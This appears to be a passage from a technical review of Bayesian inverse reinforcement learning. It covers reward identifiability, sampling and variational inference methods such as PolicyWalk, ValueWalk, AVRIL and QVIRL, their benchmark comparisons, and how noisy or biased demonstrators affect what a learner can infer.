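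In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, with $\theta$ uniform between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, in any combination. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. By an extension of Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, the robot should act on its mean estimate of $\theta$.

A human who ignores the robot makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below 0.5. The robot infers that $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 0.5, takes the mean of 0.25 and makes 90 staples. If $\theta$ is 0.49, this is a poor result, because 90 staples are worth 45.9 and 50 of each would have been worth 50. The human can prevent it by making one of each, which the robot takes to mean that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. For $\theta$ below 0.5, this is worthwhile when

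$$1 + 50 \ge 2(1 - \theta) + 90(1 - \theta),$$

or $\theta \ge 41/92$. By symmetry, the human should make one of each for any $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, about 0.446 to 0.554. Optimal behaviour in isolation is therefore not the best way to teach, even when the robot expects exactly that behaviour.

At $\theta = 0.49$ the human gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. The robot becomes certain of a false value of $\theta$, which is the worst possible result by log loss, yet it earns more because of this. If the robot knows the human's new strategy, it correctly infers that $\theta$ lies between 0.446 and 0.554, and takes the same action. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, teaching raises the expected total only from 69 to about 69.3, because it changes the behaviour only in a narrow range.

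Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid by maximum-entropy IRL. An expert demonstrator went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstrator accepted a lower return to match the features that the robot would expect under the true reward. In their illustration, this meant visiting both rewarding areas. Across 500 random rewards, the robot had lower regret and estimated the reward more accurately after instructive demonstrations. The robot was a literal learner, and the demonstrator knew which algorithm it was using. Regret was lowest when the robot assumed an intermediate level of rationality. A robot that expects perfect behaviour predicts the same trajectory for many different rewards, so the demonstrator cannot show it which one is right.

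### What unlimited data leave undetermined

Even under ideal conditions, the exact learner's loss need not approach zero. If two rewards give every possible set of demonstrations the same probability, their likelihoods cancel and their relative probability stays at its prior value. With unlimited data, the best attainable loss is the uncertainty that remains once the learner knows which group of indistinguishable rewards contains the true one. The size of these groups depends on the demonstrator.

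When the demonstrator is optimal, the groups of rewards that produce the same behaviour are very large. Building on the characterisation in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and colleagues describe these groups exactly for a demonstrator who uses every optimal action. A reward produces the same optimal behaviour as the true reward exactly when there is a function $\Psi$ of the state such that each optimal action in state $s$ attains $\Psi(s)$, counting its immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows, and every other action falls short. The group includes every positive rescaling and every potential-based shaping of the true reward, and many other rewards, because the shortfalls can be any positive size.

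A Boltzmann demonstrator with a known $\beta$ reveals those sizes. If the car in scene 1 cuts in 73.1 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$, the log odds are 1, so cutting in must be worth 1 more than merging behind. That difference is $2 - 2w$, so $w = 0.5$. A perfect driver would cut in every time for any $w$ below 1. Noise can make behaviour more informative in the long run, but only if the learner knows the exact form of the noise.

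Shaping remains possible even then. Cao and colleagues study a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, which leads to Boltzmann choices over a modified action value. They prove that for any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes $\pi$ optimal with $v$ as its value function:

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

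Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 20 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 10 independent numbers, one per state. The remaining 10 degrees of freedom are the values of $v$, which the learner may choose freely.

Setting $v$ to zero gives the reward $\frac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Rawat and Rust point out that this trivial estimate fits the observed behaviour perfectly. It also implies that the agent never cares where its actions lead, so it predicts the same behaviour however the environment changes. A learner that adopted it would expect a commuter to keep taking the same turning after the road beyond it closed.

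Skalse and colleagues find a further ambiguity when rewards can depend on the next state. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes and an expected reward of 2. The rewards for the two outcomes might be 4 and 0, or 100 and −96. Both cases produce the same behaviour in this environment, so demonstrations cannot tell them apart. If the first outcome becomes certain in a new environment, the action is worth 4 in one case and 100 in the other. They prove that the learned reward can then be arbitrary wherever the transition probabilities have changed. This particular ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

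Extra assumptions or extra data can remove the remaining freedom. Economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, which determines all the others. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model still fits perfectly but can wrongly predict how the agent responds to a change. Cao and colleagues instead compare the same agent's behaviour under two discount factors or two sets of transition probabilities. Each policy leaves its own $v$ free, but both must imply the same reward. This gives one linear equation for every state and action, and if the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. If the environments barely differ, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

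A known deadline can help in a similar way. Shortly before it, an agent has little future to consider, so its choices mostly reflect immediate rewards, while its earlier choices reflect both immediate and future rewards. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this difference also identifies a reward that stays the same over time, up to a constant.

Linear rewards with few features can avoid these problems. In the merging example, the weight on progress is fixed at 1 and only $w$ is unknown, which rules out rescaling and shaping. The designer removed the ambiguity by choosing the features, rather than resolving it with evidence.

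### Reward and rationality together

So far the learner has known the demonstrator's rationality, $\beta$. If it has to infer $\beta$ as well as $w$, a second scene may be enough. If the car faces each of the two scenes many times, the learner can estimate the log odds of cutting in, which are $\beta(2 - 2w)$ in scene 1 and $\beta(0.5 - 2w)$ in scene 2. If these log odds are 1 and $-0.5$, the only solution is $\beta = 1$ and $w = 0.5$. But this works only because the weight on progress fixes the scale of the reward and the driver follows the Boltzmann model.

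It stops working once the learner allows for systematic bias. Suppose a driver with $w = 1$ perceives only half of the true closeness to other cars. In every scene, this driver behaves exactly like one who has $w = 0.5$ and perceives closeness correctly. No further scenes of this kind can distinguish the two, because behaviour depends only on the product of the weight and the perceived fraction. Yet only the driver with poor perception would want an autonomous car to keep further away from other cars than they do themselves.

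More extreme pairs also fit. A person who always picks the best action under one reward behaves the same as a person who always picks the worst action under its negative. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann argue against relying on simplicity to rule out such cases. One very simple explanation of any behaviour is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they did, which treats every mistake as a preference. An exact learner with a prior over both rewards and biases would compute the correct joint posterior, but where two pairs predict the same behaviour, their relative probability would depend only on the prior.

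## Computational tests: how close approximate inference comes to the exact posterior

When the prior and the demonstrator model are correct, a learner's excess log loss is its expected KL divergence from the exact posterior. To isolate the error due to approximation, researchers generate demonstrations from a simulated Boltzmann demonstrator and give the learner the true $\beta$, so any remaining excess loss comes from the learner's algorithm. The main difficulty is that researchers can compute the exact posterior only in very small problems, so they usually use a slow, carefully run sampler as the reference instead.

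### PolicyWalk and its convergence theorem

Ramachandran and Amir's random-walk sampler, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of reward vectors with one reward for each state. At each step it picks a neighbouring vector at random and moves there if that vector has a higher posterior density than the current one. If the density is a third as high, it moves with probability one third and otherwise stays put. In the long run it visits each vector in proportion to that vector's posterior probability, so the average of the visited vectors estimates the posterior mean.

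Finding $Q^*$ for every proposed reward would take a lot of computation, so PolicyWalk stores the optimal policy for the current reward. For a fixed policy, the action values are a linear function of the rewards and are quick to compute. The algorithm then checks whether any action has a higher value under the proposed reward than the one the policy chooses. It plans again only if one does, starting from the old policy, which usually needs few changes.

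The convergence theorem assumes a uniform prior on rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, with $R_{\max}$ shrinking in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of states. The walk then comes within an error of $\epsilon$ in a number of steps proportional to $N^2 \log(1/\epsilon)$. As noted earlier, the proof omits the denominators of the Boltzmann probabilities, but it can be repaired. It relies on a lemma that a random walk converges quickly if the log density is smooth and close to concave. Since rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in magnitude, action values are at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in magnitude. The log probability of one choice, including the denominator, therefore varies by at most $4\beta R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ across all the rewards. The proof implicitly assumes at most $N$ observed choices, so when $R_{\max}$ is proportional to $1/N$, the log probability of all the choices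 together varies by less than a constant. A function that varies this little is close to concave, so the lemma still applies.

The repair also shows that the condition is restrictive. With 100 states, $R_{\max} = 1/100$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of two actions can differ by at most 0.2, so a demonstrator with two options picks the better one at most 55 per cent of the time. The bound also omits a factor of $e^{4\beta/(1-\gamma)} = e^{40}$, about $2 \times 10^{17}$, even in the original proof. The theorem therefore describes how the amount of computation grows with the number of states, but it doesn't give a practical running time.

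Ramachandran and Amir say that the condition is "not really a restriction", because one can scale the rewards back up after computing the mean. Scaling leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but if the rewards are $N$ times smaller, $\beta$ must be $N$ times larger to describe the same demonstrator, and the bound then grows exponentially with $N$.

Ramachandran and Amir also checked their posterior directly on a 16-state problem. They plotted the sampled rewards of two states beside the rewards that had produced the same trajectory in simulation, and the two clouds of points looked alike. The simulated rewards are a good reference because they don't depend on the sampler. But comparing only two of the 16 rewards by eye could easily miss a moderate error.

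### Point estimates

Many algorithms avoid sampling by returning a single reward. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), search for the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the reward with the highest posterior density. Their algorithm tries to maximise the log posterior by taking small gradient steps. It stores every policy it has solved, and when a step reaches a reward in the behavioural equivalence class of a stored policy, it reuses the earlier results. This made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. They also prove that several earlier algorithms, including maximum entropy IRL, compute MAP estimates for suitable choices of prior and likelihood.

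They argue that the MAP estimate is both better than the posterior mean and faster to find. The mean averages over many rewards that don't fit the demonstrations, so its optimal policy may contradict them. In their example, five states form a chain. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero in between, so an optimal agent always tries to move right. The learner sees the optimal action in every state and has to infer only the two end rewards. The optimal policy for the MAP estimate is correct, but the one for the posterior mean chooses the jump in the leftmost state.

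This is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem that planning for the posterior mean gives the highest expected return, because the theorem averages over the posterior and the example concerns one reward. The example also favours the MAP estimate. Choi and Kim say that the prior mean equals the true reward, since they use normal priors centred on 0.1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1. However, they allow only rewards between 0 and 1, which moves the prior means to about 0.47 and 0.54. The prior still peaks at the true reward, which helps MAP estimation because it looks for the posterior's peak. But they report that the MAP policy was also correct with a uniform prior, which has no peak.

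Choi and Kim's results on larger grids are more mixed than their summary, which calls the MAP estimate "consistently better" than the sampled mean. When the learner had the true Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate was slightly closer to the true weights (an error of 0.83 versus 0.86 in the smallest problem) and lost less return. With a uniform prior, it was further from the true weights in all four problems where both methods produced results, but lost less return in three of them. The comparison also doesn't separate the choice of estimate from sampling error, because a sampler that hasn't converged gives a poor estimate of the posterior mean. The gradient search's speed advantage is clearer, as they give results for up to 1,024 weights with it but for no more than 256 with the sampler.

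A point estimate discards the uncertainty, so two posteriors with the same peak give the same estimate even if one is much wider. A learner that puts all its probability on one reward has infinite log loss unless that reward is exactly right. In the merging example, acting on the most probable $w$ instead of the mean more than tripled the expected shortfall.

Uncertainty also matters to a risk-averse agent. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) describe a grid where the shortest route to the goal crosses an unfamiliar cell, and the one demonstration doesn't show whether that cell is safe or harmful. Under the posterior mean, the short route is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2. If the agent subtracts two standard deviations from the unknown reward, the short route is worth only 2.7, and the agent takes the detour. The agent couldn't do this calculation with a point estimate, which has no standard deviation.

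### ValueWalk: sampling action values instead of rewards

PolicyWalk proposes a reward and must then plan to find the action values. In ValueWalk (2024), Bajgar and colleagues reverse this order. Their sampler proposes action values and derives the rewards from the Bellman equation:

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

For example, suppose an action is worth 5 and leads to a state whose two actions are worth 4 and 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for the first action must be $5 - 0.9 \times 6 = -0.4$. The sampler computes the prior density from the rewards and the likelihood from the action values, so it never has to plan. It can also compute gradients, so it can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient to propose distant points that are still probable, whereas PolicyWalk takes small steps without using gradients.

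ValueWalk needs a correction because converting rewards to action values stretches some regions more than others. The correction multiplies the prior density by the determinant of $I - \gamma \bar{P}$, where $\bar{P}$ contains the probabilities of moving from each state and action to the next under the best policy. Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting this factor made no significant difference to their samples, but it can matter in other problems, such as one with a single state in which the agent can stay or leave for good. If staying is best and $\gamma$ is again 0.9, the reward for staying is a tenth of its action value, so the factor is 0.1, compared with 1 if leaving is best. Omitting the factor would therefore give ten times too much relative weight to rewards that favour staying.

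Bajgar and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the sampled rewards follow the exact posterior in the long run. In practice, they replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth approximation to get usable gradients, and this replacement slightly changes the distribution they sample.

One experiment compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk on a nine-cell grid with 50 demonstrated steps. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two samplers' distributions for any of the nine rewards. This is good evidence that both samplers are correct on a small problem, but the test looked at each reward separately, so it would miss errors in how the rewards vary together.

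Speed comparisons between samplers must allow for the fact that successive samples resemble each other. A thousand correlated samples might be as informative as a hundred independent ones, which statisticians call an effective sample size of 100. Bajgar and colleagues measured the seconds per effective sample, and included a version of PolicyWalk that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo:

| Sampler | 9 cells | 36 cells | 144 cells |
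|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

ValueWalk is about 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk at 144 cells. Better proposals account for a factor of 13, and sampling action values for the remaining factor of 24.

The samples also show why simpler descriptions of the posterior can fail. The demonstrator in the nine-cell grid heads for a corner cell that ends the episode. That cell's reward may be positive, or it may be slightly negative but let the demonstrator escape worse cells, so it can be negative only if other rewards are negative too. Some rewards are tightly correlated, some have strongly skewed distributions, and some pairs have a sharp boundary where one reward can't exceed a certain multiple of the other.

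ValueWalk can also handle continuous states by sampling the parameters of a small neural network that computes action values. On three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft, each run took between 2 and 19 hours.

### AVRIL: a reward distribution tied to one set of action values

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar, 2021) introduced AVRIL, which converged in one to five minutes on the same control tasks. AVRIL uses variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. The designer picks a simple family of distributions, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to find the member $q$ closest to the posterior $p$.

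The usual measure of how close an approximation $q$ is to the exact posterior $p$ is $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, because an algorithm can minimise it without knowing the denominator in Bayes' rule. A learner's excess log loss is the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$. The difference matters when the family of distributions from which $q$ is chosen is too simple to match $p$. Suppose the exact posterior for two rewards is Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, and the family treats the rewards as independent. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ then gives each reward a standard deviation 0.44 times the correct one, so 90 per cent intervals would contain the true reward 53 per cent of the time.

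AVRIL has another source of overconfidence. One neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and a second outputs a single estimate of the action values. A penalty with weight $\lambda$ keeps the two roughly consistent with the Bellman equation. Knowing the action values exactly would determine the rewards exactly, so tying the rewards to a single estimate makes their distribution too narrow.

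AVRIL's uncertainty estimates therefore depend largely on $\lambda$. In Bajgar and colleagues' test on a nine-cell grid, the standard deviations should have been between 40 and 64. With $\lambda = 0.1$, AVRIL essentially returned the prior. With $\lambda = 0.2$, its standard deviations were below 0.2 in five cells, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ they were below 0.001 in eight cells.

The original AVRIL also learns nothing about states that don't appear in the demonstrations, because it doesn't use the transition probabilities. In the ValueWalk experiments, the demonstrator avoided a dangerous cell, and AVRIL left that cell's reward close to its prior. Bajgar and colleagues fixed this in a modified version, which they used in the later grid-world comparisons.

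### QVIRL: a joint distribution over action values

Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), from August 2026, combines ideas from ValueWalk and AVRIL. It uses optimisation instead of sampling, but it keeps a full distribution over the action values and derives the rewards from them. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. These outputs define a Gaussian distribution over all the action values, in which pairs with similar embeddings have strongly correlated values. The correlations matter because the demonstrations depend only on differences between action values, so they can leave little uncertainty about a difference but much about either value.

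Deriving the rewards requires the distribution of $\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two Gaussian variables with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the mean of the larger one is exactly

$$\mu_1 \Phi(\nu) + \mu_2 \Phi(-\nu) + \omega \varphi(\nu), \qquad \nu = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\omega},$$

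where $\omega$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. A similar formula gives the variance. Clark's method replaces the maximum with a Gaussian that has this mean and variance, compares it with the next action's value, and repeats until it has included every action.

If two independent action values have means of 5 and 4 and standard deviations of 1, their maximum has a mean of 5.20 and a standard deviation of 0.87. A simpler method, which always uses the action with the higher mean, would give a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this method would overestimate the reward of an action leading to this state by 0.18. Bajgar and colleagues found that it still works well in most cases.

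The probability of a demonstrated action also has to be averaged over the uncertain action values, and this average has no known formula. QVIRL approximates it by shrinking the differences between action values according to how uncertain they are. For the same two actions and $\beta = 2$, the better action has a probability of 0.88 if the values are certain and about 0.75 after shrinking.

QVIRL then adjusts the network to minimise

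$$-\sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[P(a \mid s, Q^*)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(r) \,\|\, P(r)\big).$$

The first term rewards predicting the demonstrations well, and the second penalises reward distributions far from the prior. Bajgar and colleagues describe this objective as similar to the standard variational one, but QVIRL takes the logarithm of the average probability instead of averaging the logarithm, so the two have different solutions. In the merging example, if the algorithm could choose any distribution over the four values of $w$ after scene 1, the standard objective would give the exact posterior of 0.440, 0.366, 0.134 and 0.060. QVIRL's objective would give a more spread-out distribution of 0.402, 0.319, 0.156 and 0.123. QVIRL would therefore differ from the exact posterior even if its Gaussian family could represent that posterior.

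### The 2026 comparison

Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random 8×8 grid worlds. For each grid, the methods received five demonstrations of at most five steps from a Boltzmann demonstrator, along with its true $\beta$ of 2. The researchers used 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid as a stand-in for the exact posterior. They also gave AVRIL some extra help by choosing its $\lambda$ to match ValueWalk as closely as possible on ten separate grids.

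| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.432 | −2.437 | −7.568 |
| True rewards inside 90% intervals | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.521 |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside 90% intervals | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.727 |
| Total variation distance from ValueWalk's predicted actions | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
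| Normalised return when planning for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The total variation distance is the share of probability that two predictions assign to different actions. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 100.

By most of these measures QVIRL is close to ValueWalk. AVRIL is far too confident, since its 90 per cent intervals miss almost half of the true rewards. But coverage alone is weak evidence of accuracy. The experimenters drew the true rewards from the learners' prior, so a learner that returned the prior without using the demonstrations would also have 90 per cent coverage.

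The log density is more informative. Each cell's reward has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 3, which would score about −2.52 on average. With at most 25 observed choices and 64 unknown rewards, even ValueWalk improves on this by only about 0.09. QVIRL keeps nearly all of that improvement. AVRIL scores −7.568, much worse than the prior, so by this measure discarding the data would have been better than using AVRIL's approximation.

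QVIRL predicts behaviour less accurately than its reward intervals suggest. Its predictions differ from ValueWalk's in where they place about 21 per cent of the probability across actions, which isn't much better than AVRIL's 25 per cent. QVIRL can estimate the uncertainty about each reward correctly and still be wrong about how the rewards combine to determine a choice.

The tails of QVIRL's distribution also seem less accurate than the middle. Bajgar and colleagues had each learner maximise its average return over the worst tenth of the rewards in its own posterior, then scored the resulting policies using ValueWalk's posterior. Planning for these bad cases raised ValueWalk's worst-tenth return from 59.9 to 62.1. It raised QVIRL's only from 49.0 to 49.7, and lowered QVIRL's expected return from 106.4 to 89.6. AVRIL gained the most, with its return under the true reward rising from −22.2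 to 36.7.

AVRIL's return of −22.2 comes from planning with its mean reward. AVRIL was originally designed to take its policy directly from the network that estimates action values, so this return measures the quality of its reward estimate, not how well AVRIL normally imitates a demonstrator.

### Good returns from poor posteriors

A high return is weak evidence of an accurate posterior, because a learner with the right mean reward behaves well even if the rest of its posterior is wrong. All the methods Bajgar and colleagues tested on the simulated spacecraft and motorway tasks eventually matched the expert's return, but QVIRL needed fewer demonstrations. With a single demonstration, QVIRL predicted unseen expert actions well, while the other methods overfitted.

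They also tested the methods on two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders, using 20 demonstrations and only screen pixels as input. The comparison included behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward, and IQ-Learn, which gives a point estimate of action values. The log likelihoods measure how well each method predicted expert actions in demonstrations it hadn't seen, and values closer to zero are better.

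| Method | Pong return | Pong log likelihood | Space Invaders return | Space Invaders log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

The methods rank differently on return than on predicting the expert. In Space Invaders, AVRIL's return was within 7 per cent of QVIRL's, although its predictions were far worse. In Pong, AVRIL predicted the expert better than behavioural cloning did but still lost on average. QVIRL's returns were close to IQ-Learn's, and its predictions were the best in both games. Part of its lead in prediction may come from the scoring, because QVIRL averages over its uncertainty, which softens confident mistakes, while the other methods are scored on a single set of probabilities.

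The Atari results show only that QVIRL can learn useful behaviour at this scale. Neither column measures the accuracy of its posterior over rewards, since no sampler can yet supply a reference posterior for a game played from pixels. There is also some reason to expect its uncertainty estimates to be less reliable here than in a small grid, where Bayes' rule fixes the balance between the two terms of the objective. In continuous spaces, QVIRL compares its distribution with the prior only at sampled points, and its designers must choose how heavily to weight that comparison, so the estimated uncertainty depends partly on their choice.

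### Uncertainty for choosing queries

Active learning is a harder test of a posterior, because the learner uses its own uncertainty to choose which demonstration to request next. In the grid worlds, each learner could make up to 30 queries, each time picking the starting cell whose demonstration it expected to be most informative about the reward. QVIRL learned nearly as well as ValueWalk. AVRIL did much worse and stopped improving after about ten queries, as one would expect if its posterior were overconfident. In the spacecraft task, QVIRL's queries led to much better landings than random ones, but there was again no reference posterior.

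Two earlier studies of active learning also tried variational inference but gave it up after finding AVRIL's uncertainty estimates too unreliable to guide queries (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024; *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). All the evidence here against AVRIL comes from papers that share an author, Ondrej Bajgar, who also developed the two competing methods. The failures are large and consistent, but an independent test would be valuable.

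Both studies used sampling instead, which took up most of their computing time. The sampler starts from scratch after each demonstration. In the first study, collecting 200 samples took about 20 seconds, compared with about six seconds for choosing the query. In the second, an update took from five seconds on a small structured grid to about five minutes on a 10×10 grid with a separate reward for each cell. At five minutes per update, a run of 150 queries would take 12.5 hours.

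The faster sampler, ValueWalk, isn't always usable either. Bajgar and colleagues found it unsuitable for a grid of 36 cells with only three unknown rewards, one for each type of terrain, and went back to PolicyWalk. This is probably because ValueWalk proposes values for all the cells and then derives a reward for each one. Almost all such proposals would give different rewards to cells of the same type, which the prior rules out.

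Even accurate samples can be hard to summarise. The second study measured the learner's uncertainty on the 10×10 grid using the entropy of a distribution over 100 rewards. The usual estimator, based on distances between neighbouring samples, worked poorly in so many dimensions, so the study used the entropy of a Gaussian with the same means and covariances. This part of the evaluation therefore relied on an approximation, even though the inference used sampling.

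### How far to trust a sampled reference

ValueWalk's distances in the 2026 comparison are zero only because its samples are compared with themselves. The samples still contain random error. If the posterior standard deviation of a reward is 3, 5,000 independent samples estimate its mean with a standard error of about 0.04. If correlation reduces the effective number of samples to 500, the standard error rises to about 0.13. Estimates for the worst tenth of cases are less precise because they use only a tenth of the samples.

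ValueWalk's coverage of 0.888 is also three standard errors below 0.9, the average coverage of an exact posterior with the correct prior and demonstrator model. Sampling error or the way the experimenters built the grids may explain this. They made the tenth of cells with the highest rewards terminal, meaning the episode ends there. The learners' inputs identified the terminal cells, but the learners used the same prior for every cell, so they didn't treat terminal status as evidence of a high reward.

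The same mismatch could explain why ValueWalk was too optimistic. Its posterior predicted a normalised return of 112.1 for a policy that earned 75.4. An agent can collect rewards indefinitely only in non-terminal cells. In these grids, those cells never have rewards in the top tenth, but the learner's prior allows them to. All three learners used this prior, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the reference is the posterior for a slightly wrong prior.

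Samplers can also stay at a wrong answer for a long time. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) pooled demonstrations from two simulated experts with different rewards, and their algorithm had to infer the number of experts and which one produced each trajectory. They scored the grouping on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The sampler had found three experts and scored 0.458 after 300 passes through the data, but had found two and scored 1 after 500. Three different settings of the prior, run with the same random seed, all gave the same wrong answer at 300 passes, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that a sampler has converged.

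They also divided the trajectories among several processors to save time. With eight processors the sampler ran 4.79 times as fast, but the score fell from 0.800 to 0.140. After each pass, the program merged the processors' results and treated two experts as the same only if their weights agreed to within a millionth. Each processor adjusted the weights slightly differently, so the program counted the same expert several times.

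Chan and colleagues avoided sampling error by summing over a finite list of candidate reward functions. But in the 2026 grids, even four possible rewards for each of the 64 cells would give $4^{64}$ candidates, about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

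## Simulated demonstrators: inference from noisy and biased behaviour

Suppose the car in the merging example returns to scene 1 and merges behind. Under its true weight on closeness, $w = 0.5$, this mistake lowers its reward by 1 unit. The first two scenes had left the elimination learner with $w = 0.5$ as its only candidate. The learner now discards that too, so its posterior is undefined.

After the mistake, the probabilities for the Boltzmann learner with $\beta = 1$ change from 0.289, 0.395, 0.216 and 0.100 to 0.089, 0.275, 0.408 and 0.229. The true value, $w = 0.5$, is now less probable than $w = 1.5$, but it can recover. If the car cuts in on its next visit to scene 1, the probabilities become 0.188, 0.483, 0.264 and 0.065. The true value is then more probable than before the mistake, because a driver with $w = 0.5$ makes this mistake 27 per cent of the time and a driver with $w =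 0$ only 12 per cent. A learner with the correct mistake rate for each kind of driver can therefore learn from mistakes. For a learner that assumes $\beta = 5$, the mistake lowers the probability of the true value further, from 0.917 to 0.478.

Simulation lets experimenters change the demonstrator's behaviour and the learner's model of it separately. This is difficult with real people because, as Chan and colleagues point out, experimenters cannot choose a person's biases. To find out what the person really wants, experimenters would also have to make assumptions about the biases they are studying.

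### Eight biased planners

Chan and colleagues start from a rational planner, which repeatedly updates the value of each state:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\big(r_\theta(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big).$$

Each of their biased planners changes one part of this update, and a parameter controls how strong the change is.

| Bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann | An average weighted towards better actions replaces the maximum |
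| Illusion of control | The planner raises each transition probability to the power $n$ and rescales |
| Optimism or pessimism | The planner overweights good outcomes, or bad ones |
| Prospect | Gains and losses count logarithmically, with an extra factor for losses |
| Extremal | The best single moment counts, instead of the sum of rewards |
| Myopic discount | The discount factor is lower |
| Myopic horizon | Rewards more than $h$ steps away count for nothing |
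| Hyperbolic discounting | The discount is steep for the near future and shallow for the far future |

They simulated these planners in 20 of the small random environments described earlier, with 64 candidate rewards each and demonstrations of 3, 15 or 30 steps. In the first experiment, the learner knew both the bias and its strength and computed the exact posterior, so any difference in log loss came from the demonstrator's behaviour.

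Many settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. But with enough data, every bias except the prospect type had at least one setting that gave a lower loss than rational behaviour, and the advantage was largest with 30 steps. Strong optimism was best, followed by the illusion of control with $n = 0.1$ and the Boltzmann planner with $\beta = 10$. Despite the bias's name, a demonstrator with $n = 0.1$ underestimates their control, treating an outcome with a probability of 90 per cent as if it were about 55 per cent.

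The comparison somewhat favours the biases, because Chan and colleagues picked the best setting for each bias after seeing the results. However, they found a similar pattern in a separate gridworld.

### Why biased behaviour can be more informative

When the exact learner has a correct model of the demonstrator, its expected loss falls as the mutual information between the reward and the demonstrations rises. A bias therefore helps if it makes different rewards lead to more distinguishable behaviour.

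In scene 1, a perfect driver cuts in if $w$ is 0 or 0.5 and merges behind if it is 1.5 or 2. One observation of this driver gives 0.693 units of information about $w$, and further observations add nothing. The first observation of a noisy driver with $\beta = 1$ gives only 0.219, but this driver cuts in with a different frequency for each value of $w$, so later observations keep adding information. The noisy driver's total overtakes the perfect driver's at the eighth observation, when it reaches 0.715. This may be why longer demonstrations widened the gap in the random environments.

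Biases can also help a learner infer rewards when the demonstrator's behaviour isn't random. The gridworld has holes to avoid and two cells with unknown rewards. In one layout, a rational person takes a detour to reach the larger reward, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so a learner can tell from their route whether it is.

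Chan and colleagues also proved two extreme versions of this result. In the first, one action earns $\theta$, which is always positive, and every other action earns nothing. A rational agent always takes the rewarded action, so its behaviour reveals nothing about $\theta$. A planner that uses a different policy as a code for each value of $\theta$ reveals it completely. Such a code is not a realistic human bias, but the second proof uses the Boltzmann model, in which the agent takes the rewarded action with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\beta\theta})$. This probability is different for every $\theta$, so anyone who knows it exactly can recover $\theta$.

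That probability can be hard to estimate from behaviour. With $\beta = 1$, an agent with $\theta = 10$ errs about once in 22,000 choices and an agent with $\theta = 11$ about once in 60,000. The proof concerns the information in the policy itself, but a realistic number of demonstrations may contain almost none of that information.

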